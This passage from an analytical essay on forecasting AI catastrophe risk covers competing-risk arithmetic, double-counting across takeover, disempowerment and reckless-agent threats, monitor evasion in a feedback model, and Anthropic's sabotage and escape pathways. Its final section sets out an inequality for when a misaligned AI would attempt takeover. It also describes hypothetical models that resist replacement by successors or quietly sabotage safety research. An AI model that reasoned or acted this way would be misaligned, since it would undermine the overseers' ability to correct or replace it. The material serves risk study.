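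These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the hazards themselves. Doubling every hazard in the original example would change the total far more than rearranging the links between threats. But shared causes matter more for questions about particular threats. In the extended example, takeover has a stand-alone probability of 36% in the futures where reckless agents would also have caused a catastrophe, and 20% in the others. The correlation between the two threats is only 0.12, which looks negligible, so a forecaster could easily overlook this near doubling of the risk.

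Estimates for pairs of threats are also more useful here than the counterexample with 50% probabilities suggests. If a forecaster knew the three stand-alone probabilities and the exact probability of each pair occurring together, the total would have to lie between 35.1% and 37.7%. The range is narrow because the only unknown is the probability of all three occurring together, which can't be very high when each threat is fairly unlikely.

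### The survivor effect

Half of the worlds in the extended example are low-hazard at the start. About 70% of the worlds that reach 2040 without a catastrophe are low-hazard, because most of the higher-hazard worlds have had a catastrophe by then.

This changes the average hazard even if the hazard within each world stays constant. From the start of 2038, all three threats are feasible in every world, so the total hazard is constant at 1.6% a year in low-hazard worlds and 14.4% in high-hazard ones. Yet the average among the worlds still free of catastrophe falls from 6.2% a year at the start of 2038 to 5.5% at the start of 2040. If the same hazards continued, it would fall to 3.0% by 2050.

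The average hazard can therefore fall even if no world became safer. Medical statisticians call this problem frailty. If some patients are much more vulnerable than others, the death rate in a group can fall over time simply because the most vulnerable die first.

A forecaster who applies the 8% average hazard of all possible worlds to those that survive 2040 will overstate the later risk. The survivors' average is lower, but reducing it again for "a good safety record" would count the same improvement twice, since that record is why the average is lower. A further reduction needs evidence of actual changes, such as better monitoring or stricter laws.

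People who reach 2040 without a catastrophe should therefore think it more likely that they live in a low-hazard world, and also more likely that they live in a slow one. They would not have good reason to credit their safety policies, because people in a high-hazard world could have the same clean record until the day of the catastrophe.

We also learn rather little about one threat from the fact that another has not caused a catastrophe. In the example, learning that reckless agents would not have caused a catastrophe by 2040 lowers the stand-alone probability of takeover only from 21.8% to 20.1%. Most high-hazard worlds also avoid a reckless-agent catastrophe, so avoiding one is weak evidence that a world is low-hazard.

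### How explicit models represent dependence

Engineers have long analyzed machines with the worked example's method of averaging over possible worlds. *Reliability of systems with dependent components based on lattice polynomial description* (2011) uses it for components whose failure rates all depend on conditions such as temperature and pressure.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes two more general tools, Bayesian networks and copulas. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events connected by arrows, in which each event's probability depends on the events pointing to it. For example, "AI is misaligned" might point to both "agents ignore limits" and "AI attempts takeover". A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions with a chosen amount of dependence. It is convenient for someone who already has stand-alone estimates and only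 wants to link them, but it doesn't show why they are linked. A network is therefore probably better for AI, where people mostly disagree about those reasons.

One ambitious network model of AI risk, built well before 2025, included takeoff speed as a shared cause. Fast progress left less time to correct misbehaving systems and made it easier for one project to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The gradual catastrophes in the model could happen only if no project gained such an advantage, so takeover and gradual loss of control were mutually exclusive, an extreme form of negative dependence. The modellers thought that their outcomes were too sharply separated, and they left out recovery from a temporary loss of control.

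Later work put numbers on a simpler argument by Carlsmith, in which an existential catastrophe requires six steps in a row. As with the survival stories, each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. A further difficulty comes when the modeller is unsure of the inputs. For two uncertain inputs x and y,

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

so if someone who should raise x should usually raise y as well, treating them as unrelated makes the result too low. One interactive version of the six-step model had this flaw. Its builders said that the covariances were probably not zero, but they had no estimates to put in.

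The same issue caused a dispute in 2022. An analyst asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, then simulated thousands of forecasters by taking each step's answer from a randomly chosen respondent. Most of the simulated forecasters ended up with a low risk, because a single low answer makes the product small. The headline estimate was 1.6%, and the analyst concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

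Critics objected that people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. If one person gives each of the six steps 10% and another gives each 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random, step by step, gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the resulting sets combine low and high answers, which neither person's did.

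The analyst agreed that this was the method's biggest weakness, but replied that the correlations in the survey were fairly modest. When he multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the average risk was about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% for the mixed answers. He thought an error of that size was tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that opinions are widely spread, but it is less convincing for the probability of catastrophe, which depends on the average, because the average nearly doubled.

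Both sides also used correlations between people's opinions as a substitute for correlations in the world. Respondents may agree about which steps go together because they have read the same essays. A real link between two steps might also not show up in a survey if nobody had thought of it.

### Dependence from feedback

A 2026 model from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, represents how the behaviour of current AI systems affects the risk from later ones, which a fixed list of probabilities cannot do. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and correct, while cooperative work helps people detect and fix misbehaviour.

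The two affect each other over time:

- Cooperative AI and human developers accidentally produce some uncooperative behaviour, which EleutherAI calls leakage.
- Monitors catch part of it, and developers fix part of what the monitors catch.
- Whatever remains can reproduce itself in later systems and work on evading the monitors.
- Better evasion leaves more uncooperative work in place, which produces still more evasion.

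The difficulty of alignment and the quality of oversight therefore become linked, although the table of shared causes treats them as separate. A world with a lot of leakage also tends to end up with worse monitoring.

Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total and eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats any share over 10% as high-risk but says this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Either halving the leakage or roughly tripling the monitoring effort would keep the share under 10%. In 35% of simulated worlds with varied assumptions, the share stays below 10% in the long run.

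Most of the dependence comes from the feedback and very little from the inputs. EleutherAI draws seven uncertain inputs independently, including the rate of leakage and the advantage of evasion over monitoring. It then discards combinations that imply an implausibly fast change in how much misbehaviour monitors catch today, which links present and future monitoring only weakly. But a world where alignment is hard might have both more leakage and better evasion. Linking the two would create more very good and very bad worlds, and it isn't obvious whether more or fewer than 35% would then stay below the line.

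The speed of AI progress cancels out of EleutherAI's model, which measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of the calendar. A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore pass through the same sequence of states at different rates. In Gan's model, by contrast, a slower takeoff leaves more time for safety research and lowers the risk. EleutherAI's result assumes that monitoring and fixing speed up along with everything else. If auditors and legislators work at a human pace however fast AI develops, then the speed of AI progress is a shared cause.

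EleutherAI also let leakage and the spread of uncooperative behaviour fluctuate over time. With large fluctuations that include occasional extreme jumps, the share of worlds below the line falls from 35% to 20%. The share falls because a bad period can lead to a permanent loss of control, while a good period does little to make the future safer. The worked example leaves out this effect because it holds hazards constant within each world.

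The model is a limited basis for a combined risk curve. It calculates the share of work that is uncooperative, not the probability of catastrophe. It also assumes all misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour can reproduce itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. The model leaves out gradual disempowerment, so it cannot show how that threat depends on takeover.

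In the simulations, the rate of misbehaviour that monitors observe helps distinguish dangerous worlds from safe ones before a catastrophe occurs. If the observed rate is no higher than today's when AI contributes as much as people do to building new AI, the chance of staying below the 10% line rises from 35% to 60%. If the rate is higher, the chance falls to 29%. The same test separates the worlds better once AI contributes five times as much as people, with chances of 79% and 22%. However, every good path in the simulations has a bad one whose observed misbehaviour rate stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely.

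## Where do the scenarios overlap, and how is double-counting avoided?

Two threats can coincide because a shared cause drives both, or because their definitions cover some of the same futures. A forecaster has to estimate the effect of a shared cause, but can remove overlap between definitions by improving them. Someone who sees only the final percentages can easily confuse these two reasons.

Two analysts may be using different names for the same catastrophe, or they may be describing two separate events. One way to tell is to imagine a complete history of one possible future up to 2040 and count the catastrophes in it.

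### One catastrophe with two names

Suppose firms and ministries hand one job after another to AI systems. By 2036 these systems run the tax office, the courts' paperwork and most of the army's supplies. One of them then locks out its remaining human supervisors, and nobody can do anything about it. An analyst who studies institutions might call this gradual disempowerment, because the lockout completed a process that had gone on for years, while one who studies scheming AI might call it a sudden takeover, because people lost control on a particular day. Both are describing the same loss of control, so a combined estimate should count it only once.

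Suppose that, out of 100 futures, one analyst counts 15 with disempowerment, another counts 24 with a takeover, and 5 are on both lists. The union formula subtracts the 5 counted twice, for a total of 34. The independence rule would subtract only 3.6 (15% of 24), which is too few because the overlap depends on how the analysts worded their definitions, not on chance.

Stand-alone probabilities are also hard to interpret here, because removing the threat of takeover removes this story's last step. The forecaster must then decide whether the remaining steps are still a catastrophe, which depends on whether people would ever have regained control of the tax office and the army.

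The simplest way to avoid double-counting is to define takeover and disempowerment so that they can't overlap. For example, a forecaster could count an AI's seizure of power as a takeover only if people still had a plausible chance of preventing the catastrophe shortly before the attempt began, and as disempowerment otherwise. Analysts may still disagree about how to classify a given future, but none can be counted under both.

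Double-counting is a particular risk with very broad threat models. *Threat Model Literature Review* says that Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has the strength of encapsulating many other threat models, though this may also be a weakness, since specificity is important. An estimate based on such a broad argument already includes most stories about a single AI escaping from its developer, so adding a separate figure for those would count them twice.

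### Two events in the same future

Suppose that AI agents trying to finish a task wreck a country's power grid in 2031, and tens of thousands of people die. In the emergency, the government gives an AI system wide powers to restore services, and in 2033 that system uses them to seize control. These are two events, and the first led to the second.

If the definition of catastrophe includes mass deaths, the forecaster should count this future in 2031 and not again in 2033. If it includes only extinction and permanent loss of control, the grid failure is part of how the takeover happened, and the forecaster should count this future only in 2033.

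Chains like this can also be undercounted. If only permanent outcomes count, the stand-alone probability for reckless agents excludes this future, because the grid failure alone would not have been a catastrophe. The stand-alone probability for takeover also excludes it, because the AI system would never have received its emergency powers without the grid failure. Combining the two probabilities would therefore leave this future out. To include it, a forecaster has to let a reckless incident raise the hazard of takeover.

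A threat that works by making other threats worse is especially easy to count twice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage as an AI model's use of its access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of future catastrophes. Anthropic gave priority to forms of sabotage that could cause a relative increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe from automated research. It reasoned that a 50% increase would make the expected harm from sabotage about half that from those catastrophes.

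Suppose the risk from automated research is 10% without sabotage and 15% with it. Experts who estimate that risk will probably include sabotage, so they will say 15%. Adding another 5 percentage points for sabotage would give 20% and count those 5 points twice.

### Three rules for labelling a catastrophe

A forecaster estimating total risk only has to count each possible future once. Dividing that total among the threats also requires a rule that gives each catastrophe one label.

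One rule is to use the threat that first took humanity past the point of no return. This produces first-cause probabilities.

Another way to avoid double-counting is to classify each catastrophe by its underlying cause, as doctors do with deaths on death certificates. The World Health Organization defines this as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading directly to death. If someone breaks a hip in a fall, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies of it, the underlying cause is the fall.

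A forecaster can also use what lawyers call the "but-for" test to find the threat without which the catastrophe would not have happened. The forecaster imagines the same future with each threat removed in turn and asks whether a catastrophe still occurs by the deadline.

Consider a story that involves all three threats:

- In 2030, reckless agents destroy a country's tax and benefit records. Nobody dies. To restore services, the government hands the work of its civil service to AI and dismisses the staff.
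- By 2034, nobody can run the state without these systems or switch them off. People have lost their last plausible chance of preventing what comes next.
- In 2036, an AI seizes power and uses it against people's interests.

Suppose we also know what would have happened otherwise. The government had planned the same handover to save money, so it would have happened by 2034 even if the records had survived. A state run by people would have had some chance of stopping the AI in 2036, but would have failed. If no AI had seized power, the automated state would have kept doing what its citizens wanted.

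Under the point-of-no-return rule, this catastrophe counts as gradual disempowerment. Classified by underlying cause, it counts as reckless agents, because the chain began with them. Under the but-for test, it counts as a takeover, because takeover is the only one of the three threats whose removal would have prevented it.

The worked example shows how much the choice can matter. In any year, each threat's share of the new catastrophes equals its share of the total hazard. In the fast world from 2030, for instance, reckless agents cause one in eight, disempowerment two in eight and takeover five in eight. Adding up each threat's catastrophes over the years and averaging the two worlds splits the 42.7% total for 2040 into 9.8 points for reckless agents, 12.7 for disempowerment and 20.3 for takeover. The table assumes that 3 of disempowerment's 12.7 points come from futures like the story above,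 and it relabels only those futures.

| Rule for the mixed futures | Reckless agents | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First past the point of no return | 9.8% | 12.7% | 20.3% | **42.7%** |
| Underlying cause | 12.8% | 9.7% | 20.3% | **42.7%** |
| But-for test | 9.8% | 9.7% | 23.3% | **42.7%** |

(The shares add up to 42.8% because of rounding.)

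Relabeling a catastrophe leaves the total unchanged only if its date also stays the same. The story above passes the point of no return in 2034, so it belongs in the total for the start of 2035. A forecaster who relabels it as a takeover might also move its date to 2036, which would remove it from that total.

Another problem with the but-for test is that it often gives several labels or none. If the AI could have seized power only from an automated state, removing either disempowerment or takeover would have prevented the catastrophe, so both pass the test. If two threats would each have caused a catastrophe by the deadline, neither passes.

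In the worked example, futures in which removing just one threat would not prevent catastrophe are fairly common. Removing reckless agents would lower the 2040 total of 42.7 points by 7.1, removing disempowerment would lower it by 9.8, and removing takeover would lower it by 17.6. These reductions add up to about 34.6 points. The other 8.1 points are futures in which at least two threats would each have struck by 2040.

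The underlying cause can also be hard to identify. Doctors have an agreed list of diseases and injuries to choose from, but there is no such list for AI catastrophes. One could trace the story above to the agents, the company that released them too early, or the competitor that made the company hurry.

The point-of-no-return rule is probably best for a risk curve, because the same moment determines both the catastrophe's label and its date. But it tends to hide early contributors, such as the reckless agents in this story.

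### A survey that asked for a split

In 2021, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett tried to find out how researchers would divide the risk between scenarios. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divide 100% between five scenarios and "other". In outline, the five were:

- a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes control
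- many AI systems that seek influence for themselves end up in control
- AI systems pursue measurable targets that drift away from what people really want
- AI contributes to a war that would not otherwise have happened
- people deliberately misuse AI

On average, respondents gave each of the five scenarios between 15% and 18%, and gave "other" 25%. But respondents disagreed a lot. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less.

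Because respondents divided a fixed 100% among the scenarios, their probabilities could not add up to more than that. But they still had to decide where to count futures that fit more than one scenario. The survey settled one such case by excluding from the misuse scenario any misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI, so those futures counted only as war. Other boundaries were less clear, and Carlier and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive. For example, a world that slowly drifts towards the wrong targets might end with influence-seeking systems in charge.

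The survey used a but-for test, counting as an AI catastrophe any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had someone built one. Carlier and colleagues had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have realised this.

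First-cause reasoning may also have affected the answers. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they began working in the field. They may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. Carlier and colleagues noted that the lower estimates didn't necessarily mean respondents found a sudden leap in AI capability less plausible.

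The 25% for "other" is an imprecise measure of what the list missed, because at least a few of the additional scenarios that respondents described were variations on the listed ones. Most of the additional scenarios had no public write-up. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates today's AI agents, and it had no separate option for a disaster caused by reckless agents. Every answer assumed that a catastrophe had happened, so the survey can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is or when it would happen.

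### Adding up harm instead of probability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes a different approach in its section on misalignment. There, Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in its models, after subtracting what its safeguards prevent. The analysis concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, "Model 2". It divides the expected harm into three parts:

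- **Covered harm** comes from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of eight pathways that Anthropic describes. These include interfering with safety research and escaping the company's control.
- **Uncovered harm** also comes from naturally arising misalignment, but by any other route.
- **Deliberately engineered harm** comes from misalignment that a person or an AI introduced on purpose, for example by tampering with the training data.

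Anthropic then divides the covered part by kind of misalignment. It calls misalignment known if there is reason to think that it exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

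Anthropic acknowledges known misalignment but expects little harm from it. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment, but is less confident about this.

Each misaligned computation belongs in exactly one category, so none is counted twice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. He agrees that it is true but doubts that it is useful, because he doesn't know how anyone could add up the harm from individual computations.

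Expected harms can be added even where probabilities can't, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, however the parts are related. Suppose two threats each have a 10% chance of destroying a different city, and each city's loss is 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 + 10 = 20 units however often the disasters coincide. The probability of losing at least one city ranges from 10% if they always coincide to 20% if they never do, because a future in which both cities are lost counts only once towards that probability, even though it contains twice the harm.

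Adding the expected harms from two threats overstates the total if both would destroy the same thing. Suppose each threat has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which counts as 100 units of harm. A future with both still contains 100 units, not 200, so the total expected harm is 19 units if the threats are independent and 10 if they always coincide. Adding the separate figures gives 20. For existential catastrophes, a forecaster therefore has to assign the harm in each future to one cause or divide it between several. The same problem arises if one AI model disables a monitor and another exploits its absence, because neither would have caused the harm alone.

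Multiplying average values also gives too low a result if safeguards tend to fail in the cases where misalignment would do the most harm. The same error can occur in the six-step version of Carlsmith's argument.

Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and so is unlikely to have protected itself against it. Several of the other estimates rely on the same premise, that the models can't do much to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic notes that many of its claims would fail if this premise were false.

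### What the uncovered part rests on

Anthropic has no separate calculation for harm outside its eight pathways. It argues that its threat modelling is sufficient because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and the pathways cover the possibilities it could identify. It also argues that each pathway is either unlikely or one it would detect and stop in time.

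Mowshowitz finds the list useful but doesn't think that ruling out eight pathways rules out all others. He compares the problem to testing a machine-learning model on questions it has already trained on, where good results mean little. Anthropic planned its responses with these eight pathways in mind, so its success against them is weak evidence about a ninth. He also argues that the damage in the OpenAI incidents was mostly incidental, while Anthropic's analysis focuses on intentional harm.

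This seems right to me as a matter of logic, although the objection doesn't show that the uncovered harm is large.

Some safeguards, such as limits on what a model can access, would also help against routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. An outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, adds little on this point. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own document.

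Changing what a category covers can also change its estimate, even when nothing in the world has changed. In February, Anthropic's sabotage category included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August, according to Mowshowitz, the corresponding section excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its rating from "very low" to "low" over the same period. The two ratings therefore don't cover quite the same risk.

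Neither rating can go directly on a risk curve. An expected harm of 10 units could mean a 10% chance of losing 100 or a certain loss of 10, and Anthropic gives its verdict in words rather than numbers. The August analysis also excludes risk from future models, except where misalignment in current models could affect them.

### How a list changes people's estimates

Even a list of scenarios that don't overlap can produce a total that is too high, because people's estimates depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. One group gave an average of 58% for natural causes. Others judged the components separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same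 set of deaths.

Tversky and Koehler explain this by supposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People estimate a lower probability for death from "natural causes" than the sum of their estimates for each specific natural cause, because naming a disease reminds them of cases that the general phrase does not. Similarly, asking separately about reckless agents, disempowerment and takeover may produce a higher total than asking about misaligned AI as a whole.

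Either figure could be the more accurate one. Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths, so listing them brought the students' estimates closer to the truth. But students also gave higher estimates when Tversky and Koehler listed unnatural causes, which they overestimated even without the list. A forecaster who finds such a gap should recheck both figures.

Leaving something off a list has the opposite effect. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each would cause. The full diagram had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for all other problems. People who saw it gave "all other problems" an average of 7.8%.

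A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those problems now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. A third group saw a diagram without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. They gave "all other problems" 22.7%, when it should have been 61.1%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to omissions, so knowing the subject did little to prevent the error.

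Some participants may have assumed that the diagram included everything important, or they may have placed a missing problem under one of the remaining branches. Readers of a published list of AI threats could easily do the same. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people consider it more important. An analyst who divides takeover into six scenarios and leaves disempowerment as one may therefore get a higher estimate for takeover just because of the layout.

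These experiments were about familiar events with known frequencies, and nobody has such data for AI catastrophes. The effect may well be larger or smaller for AI catastrophes, but there is no obvious reason it should disappear.

### How to include "everything else"

A forecaster can add a catch-all category for catastrophes that misaligned AI causes by an unlisted route. Under the point-of-no-return rule, this category can't overlap with the others because it contains only catastrophes in which no listed threat came first.

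Suppose a forecaster using the worked example believes that such routes would cause a quarter of all catastrophes, roughly the share that respondents gave "other" in 2021. Dividing the 42.7% total by 0.75 to include these routes gives 56.9%, which is too high. The 42.7% assumes that only the three listed threats exist, but in some of the futures it counts, an unlisted threat would cause a catastrophe first.

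Adding a separate hazard for unlisted threats is more accurate. If this hazard is always a third of the listed threats' combined hazard, unlisted threats cause a quarter of the catastrophes. The cumulative hazard by 2040 then rises from 0.85 to 1.13 in the fast world and from 0.33 to 0.44 in the slow one. The total probability of catastrophe by 2040 is 51.7%, of which 12.9 points come from unlisted threats and 38.8 from the listed three.

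This method assumes that unknown threats become feasible at the same time as known ones, though they might come earlier or later. The share is also little more than a guess, but leaving the category out means setting its hazard to zero, which is harder to defend than most guesses.

If the forecaster later adds a fourth threat to the list, they should normally subtract its hazard from the catch-all category. Otherwise the total will count that threat twice, once by name and once as part of "everything else". The exception is a threat that makes the forecaster realise that the original catch-all estimate was too small.

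## Can one threat preempt another?

Once one threat causes a catastrophe that humanity can't recover from, no later threat can be the first to do so. A threat can also affect later ones without causing an irreversible catastrophe, for example if a disaster frightens governments into restricting AI, or if an AI acts early because it expects a newer model to replace it. Arithmetic can account for irreversible catastrophes, but the other cases depend on how people and AI systems react.

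### First-cause probability

The probability that a threat causes the first catastrophe by date T is

first-cause probability of threat i = ∫ λᵢ(t) S(t) dt

where the integral runs from today until T, λᵢ(t) is the hazard of threat i, and S(t) is the probability that no catastrophe of any kind has happened by time t.

We can divide the future into short intervals of length dt. Threat i causes the first catastrophe in a given interval if the world reaches that interval without a catastrophe, which has probability S(t), and the threat then causes one, which has probability λᵢ(t)dt. The probability of both is S(t)λᵢ(t)dt. Only one interval can contain the first catastrophe, so we can add these products across intervals to get the probability that threat i causes it.

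S(t) depends on the hazards of all the threats, so estimating one threat's first-cause probability requires estimating the hazards of the others too. *Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence* makes the same point about cancer. An expert on AI takeover can't give its first-cause probability without some opinion about reckless agents and gradual disempowerment.

In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) describe first-cause probability as the risk "without elimination" of competing events, and stand-alone probability as the risk "under elimination" of them. They note that a treatment can change the first-cause probability through its effect on the competing event. For example, a drug that caused fatal heart attacks would leave fewer patients to die of prostate cancer. In the same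 way, the first-cause probability of takeover would fall if reckless agents became more dangerous, even though the world would be no safer.

### First causes in the worked example

In the fast world of the worked example, the total hazard changes twice, so the calculation up to the start of 2040 has three parts.

| Years | Total hazard | Chance of reaching this period safely | Reckless agents first | Disempowerment first | Takeover first |
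| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–2028 | 1% a year | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 3% a year | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 2030–2039 | 8% a year | 95.1% | 6.5% | 13.1% | 32.7% |

From 2030, for instance, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.8), or 55.1%. Multiplying by the 95.1% chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe gives 52.4%. Each threat's share of that 52.4% is proportional to its hazard.

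The slow world works the same way. Averaging the two gives the combined first-cause probabilities.

| By the start of 2040 | Reckless agents | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone probability | 11.3% | 15.5% | 24.4% | 51.3% |
| First-cause probability, fast world | 9.5% | 15.0% | 32.7% | 57.3% |
| First-cause probability, slow world | 10.0% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 28.1% |
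| **First-cause probability, combined** | **9.8%** | **12.7%** | **20.3%** | **42.7%** |

Apart from rounding, the first-cause probabilities add up to the correct total.

In about 10% of futures, another catastrophe happens before takeover becomes feasible. The figure is 4.9% in the fast world and 15.6% in the slow one, where there is more time for one to happen first. But most of those futures would not have had a takeover by 2040 anyway, so these early catastrophes lower the probability of takeover by only about 1.7 percentage points. Other catastrophes that happen after takeover becomes feasible, but before it occurs, lower the probability by another 2.5 points.

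Later threats can also preempt earlier ones. Reckless agents become dangerous first in both worlds, so the 1.5-point drop in their probability comes entirely from threats that start later. Their stand-alone probability is higher in the fast world than in the slow one (12.2% against 10.4%), but their first-cause probability is lower (9.5% against 10.0%). Faster progress gives reckless agents more time to cause a catastrophe, but it also leaves much more time for a takeover to happen first.

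### What first causes cannot reveal

If someone could watch a million copies of history and record the time and cause of the first catastrophe in each, they would know the first-cause probabilities almost exactly. They still couldn't tell how dependent the threats were on one another.

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) considers an animal exposed to several possible causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that were the only cause. The animal dies at the earliest of these ages, so an experimenter never sees the others. Tsiatis proved that for any pattern of ages and causes of death, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same pattern. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly even if the risks are strongly related.

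The error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the chance of escaping one risk until age t₁ and the other until age t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

If the first risk were the only one, 37% of the animals would survive to age 10. An analyst who assumed the risks were independent would calculate 14%, even with unlimited data.

The same thing happens in the version of the worked example with low-hazard and high-hazard worlds. The true stand-alone probability of takeover is 21.8%, but an analyst who knew every first-cause probability at every date and assumed the threats were independent would estimate 18.9%. The estimate is too low because many of the worlds most prone to takeover drop out early.

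Without any assumption about how the threats depend on each other, the analyst can only set limits on a threat's stand-alone probability. In the original example, takeover comes first in 20.3% of futures and another threat comes first in 22.4%. Without that other threat, takeover might have happened by 2040 in all of those 22.4% or in none of them, so its stand-alone probability could be anything from 20.3% to 42.7%. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes bounds of this kind as wide and uninformative.

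An analyst who knew every stand-alone probability would still have to assume that the dependence between the threats belongs to a particular mathematical family, according to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013).

Medical statisticians have partial solutions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on patients' characteristics solve the problem. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) assumes that some characteristics affect one risk but not another. The data may refute this assumption but can't directly confirm it.

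None of this helps much with AI, because we can observe only one history, and we hope it will contain no catastrophe. Tsiatis's advice is more useful. He thought a realistic treatment required studying the biology more closely, such as whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia. The equivalent for AI is to ask what makes each threat likely and whether the same conditions would also make the others likely.

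The answer to a question such as "what if takeover were impossible?" also depends on why it is impossible. *Competing risks and the clinical community* illustrates this with a world in which nobody dies of lung cancer. If better chemotherapy is the reason, deaths from other causes may not change, but if people have stopped smoking, fewer of them will die of heart disease too. Barrett and Coolen (2014), in *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks*, similarly argue that "disabling" one risk generally alters the others, because the risks share biological pathways.

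Solving alignment might rule out AI takeover but make disempowerment more likely, whereas a ban on the most capable systems would probably reduce all three threats. The worked example keeps the other hazards unchanged, so it doesn't account for these effects.

### Would an AI strike early if it expected to be replaced?

An AI's decision about when to act may depend on which AIs will come after it. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that most AIs should expect their developers to replace them before AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity. An AI that wanted to cause trouble would gain nothing by waiting to be switched off, so it should act even if its chance of success is low.

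*Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, an online essay, adds that an AI may fear its own successors, because until it can solve the alignment problem for itself, it can't be sure a more powerful model will share its goals. It might therefore try desperately to stop the new model's release, perhaps by persuading all its users to contact their politicians. The argument stops applying once the AI can align a successor, because it then has good reason to want one. One reader doubts the premise, since an assistant that only pursues the task in front of it might help improve itself without worrying about whether its goals survive.

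The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose an attempt would succeed with probability p now and probability q in a year's time, and c is the chance that the AI will still be in use in a year with its goals intact. If it cares only about success, it should wait when

c × q > p

If waiting a year would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 1% to 10%, it should wait as long as it has more than a 10% chance of lasting the year. *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes this as a trade-off between "goal decay" and improving odds. Further training might change the AI's goals by accident, and its developers might correct them or replace the model with a better one. According to the essay, the first takeover attempt may therefore come from a weaker AI than people expect, and so may be easier to defeat.

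The inequality leaves out what the AI could do instead of attempting a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned model that can do all of a company's software engineering in March 2028. The model finds several security holes in its data centre, but no plan with a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages safety research instead of ever attempting a takeover. Its successor, released in December 2028, eventually takes over.

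According to Redwood Research, an early AI might help a successor because their goals happen to be similar, because it hopes for a reward later, or because it can influence the successor's training. None of these reasons is very reliable. If the company failed to align the early AI, for instance, that AI may not manage to align the next one in secret. Redwood therefore proposes that companies offer to donate money to a foundation that acts on the early AI's behalf if it honestly helps with safety.

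A reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests other peaceful options, such as trading with people, campaigning for legal rights and arguing publicly for its values. An AI with these options could lose them if it attacked and failed, so the prospect of being replaced soon is not enough to make a risky attack worthwhile.

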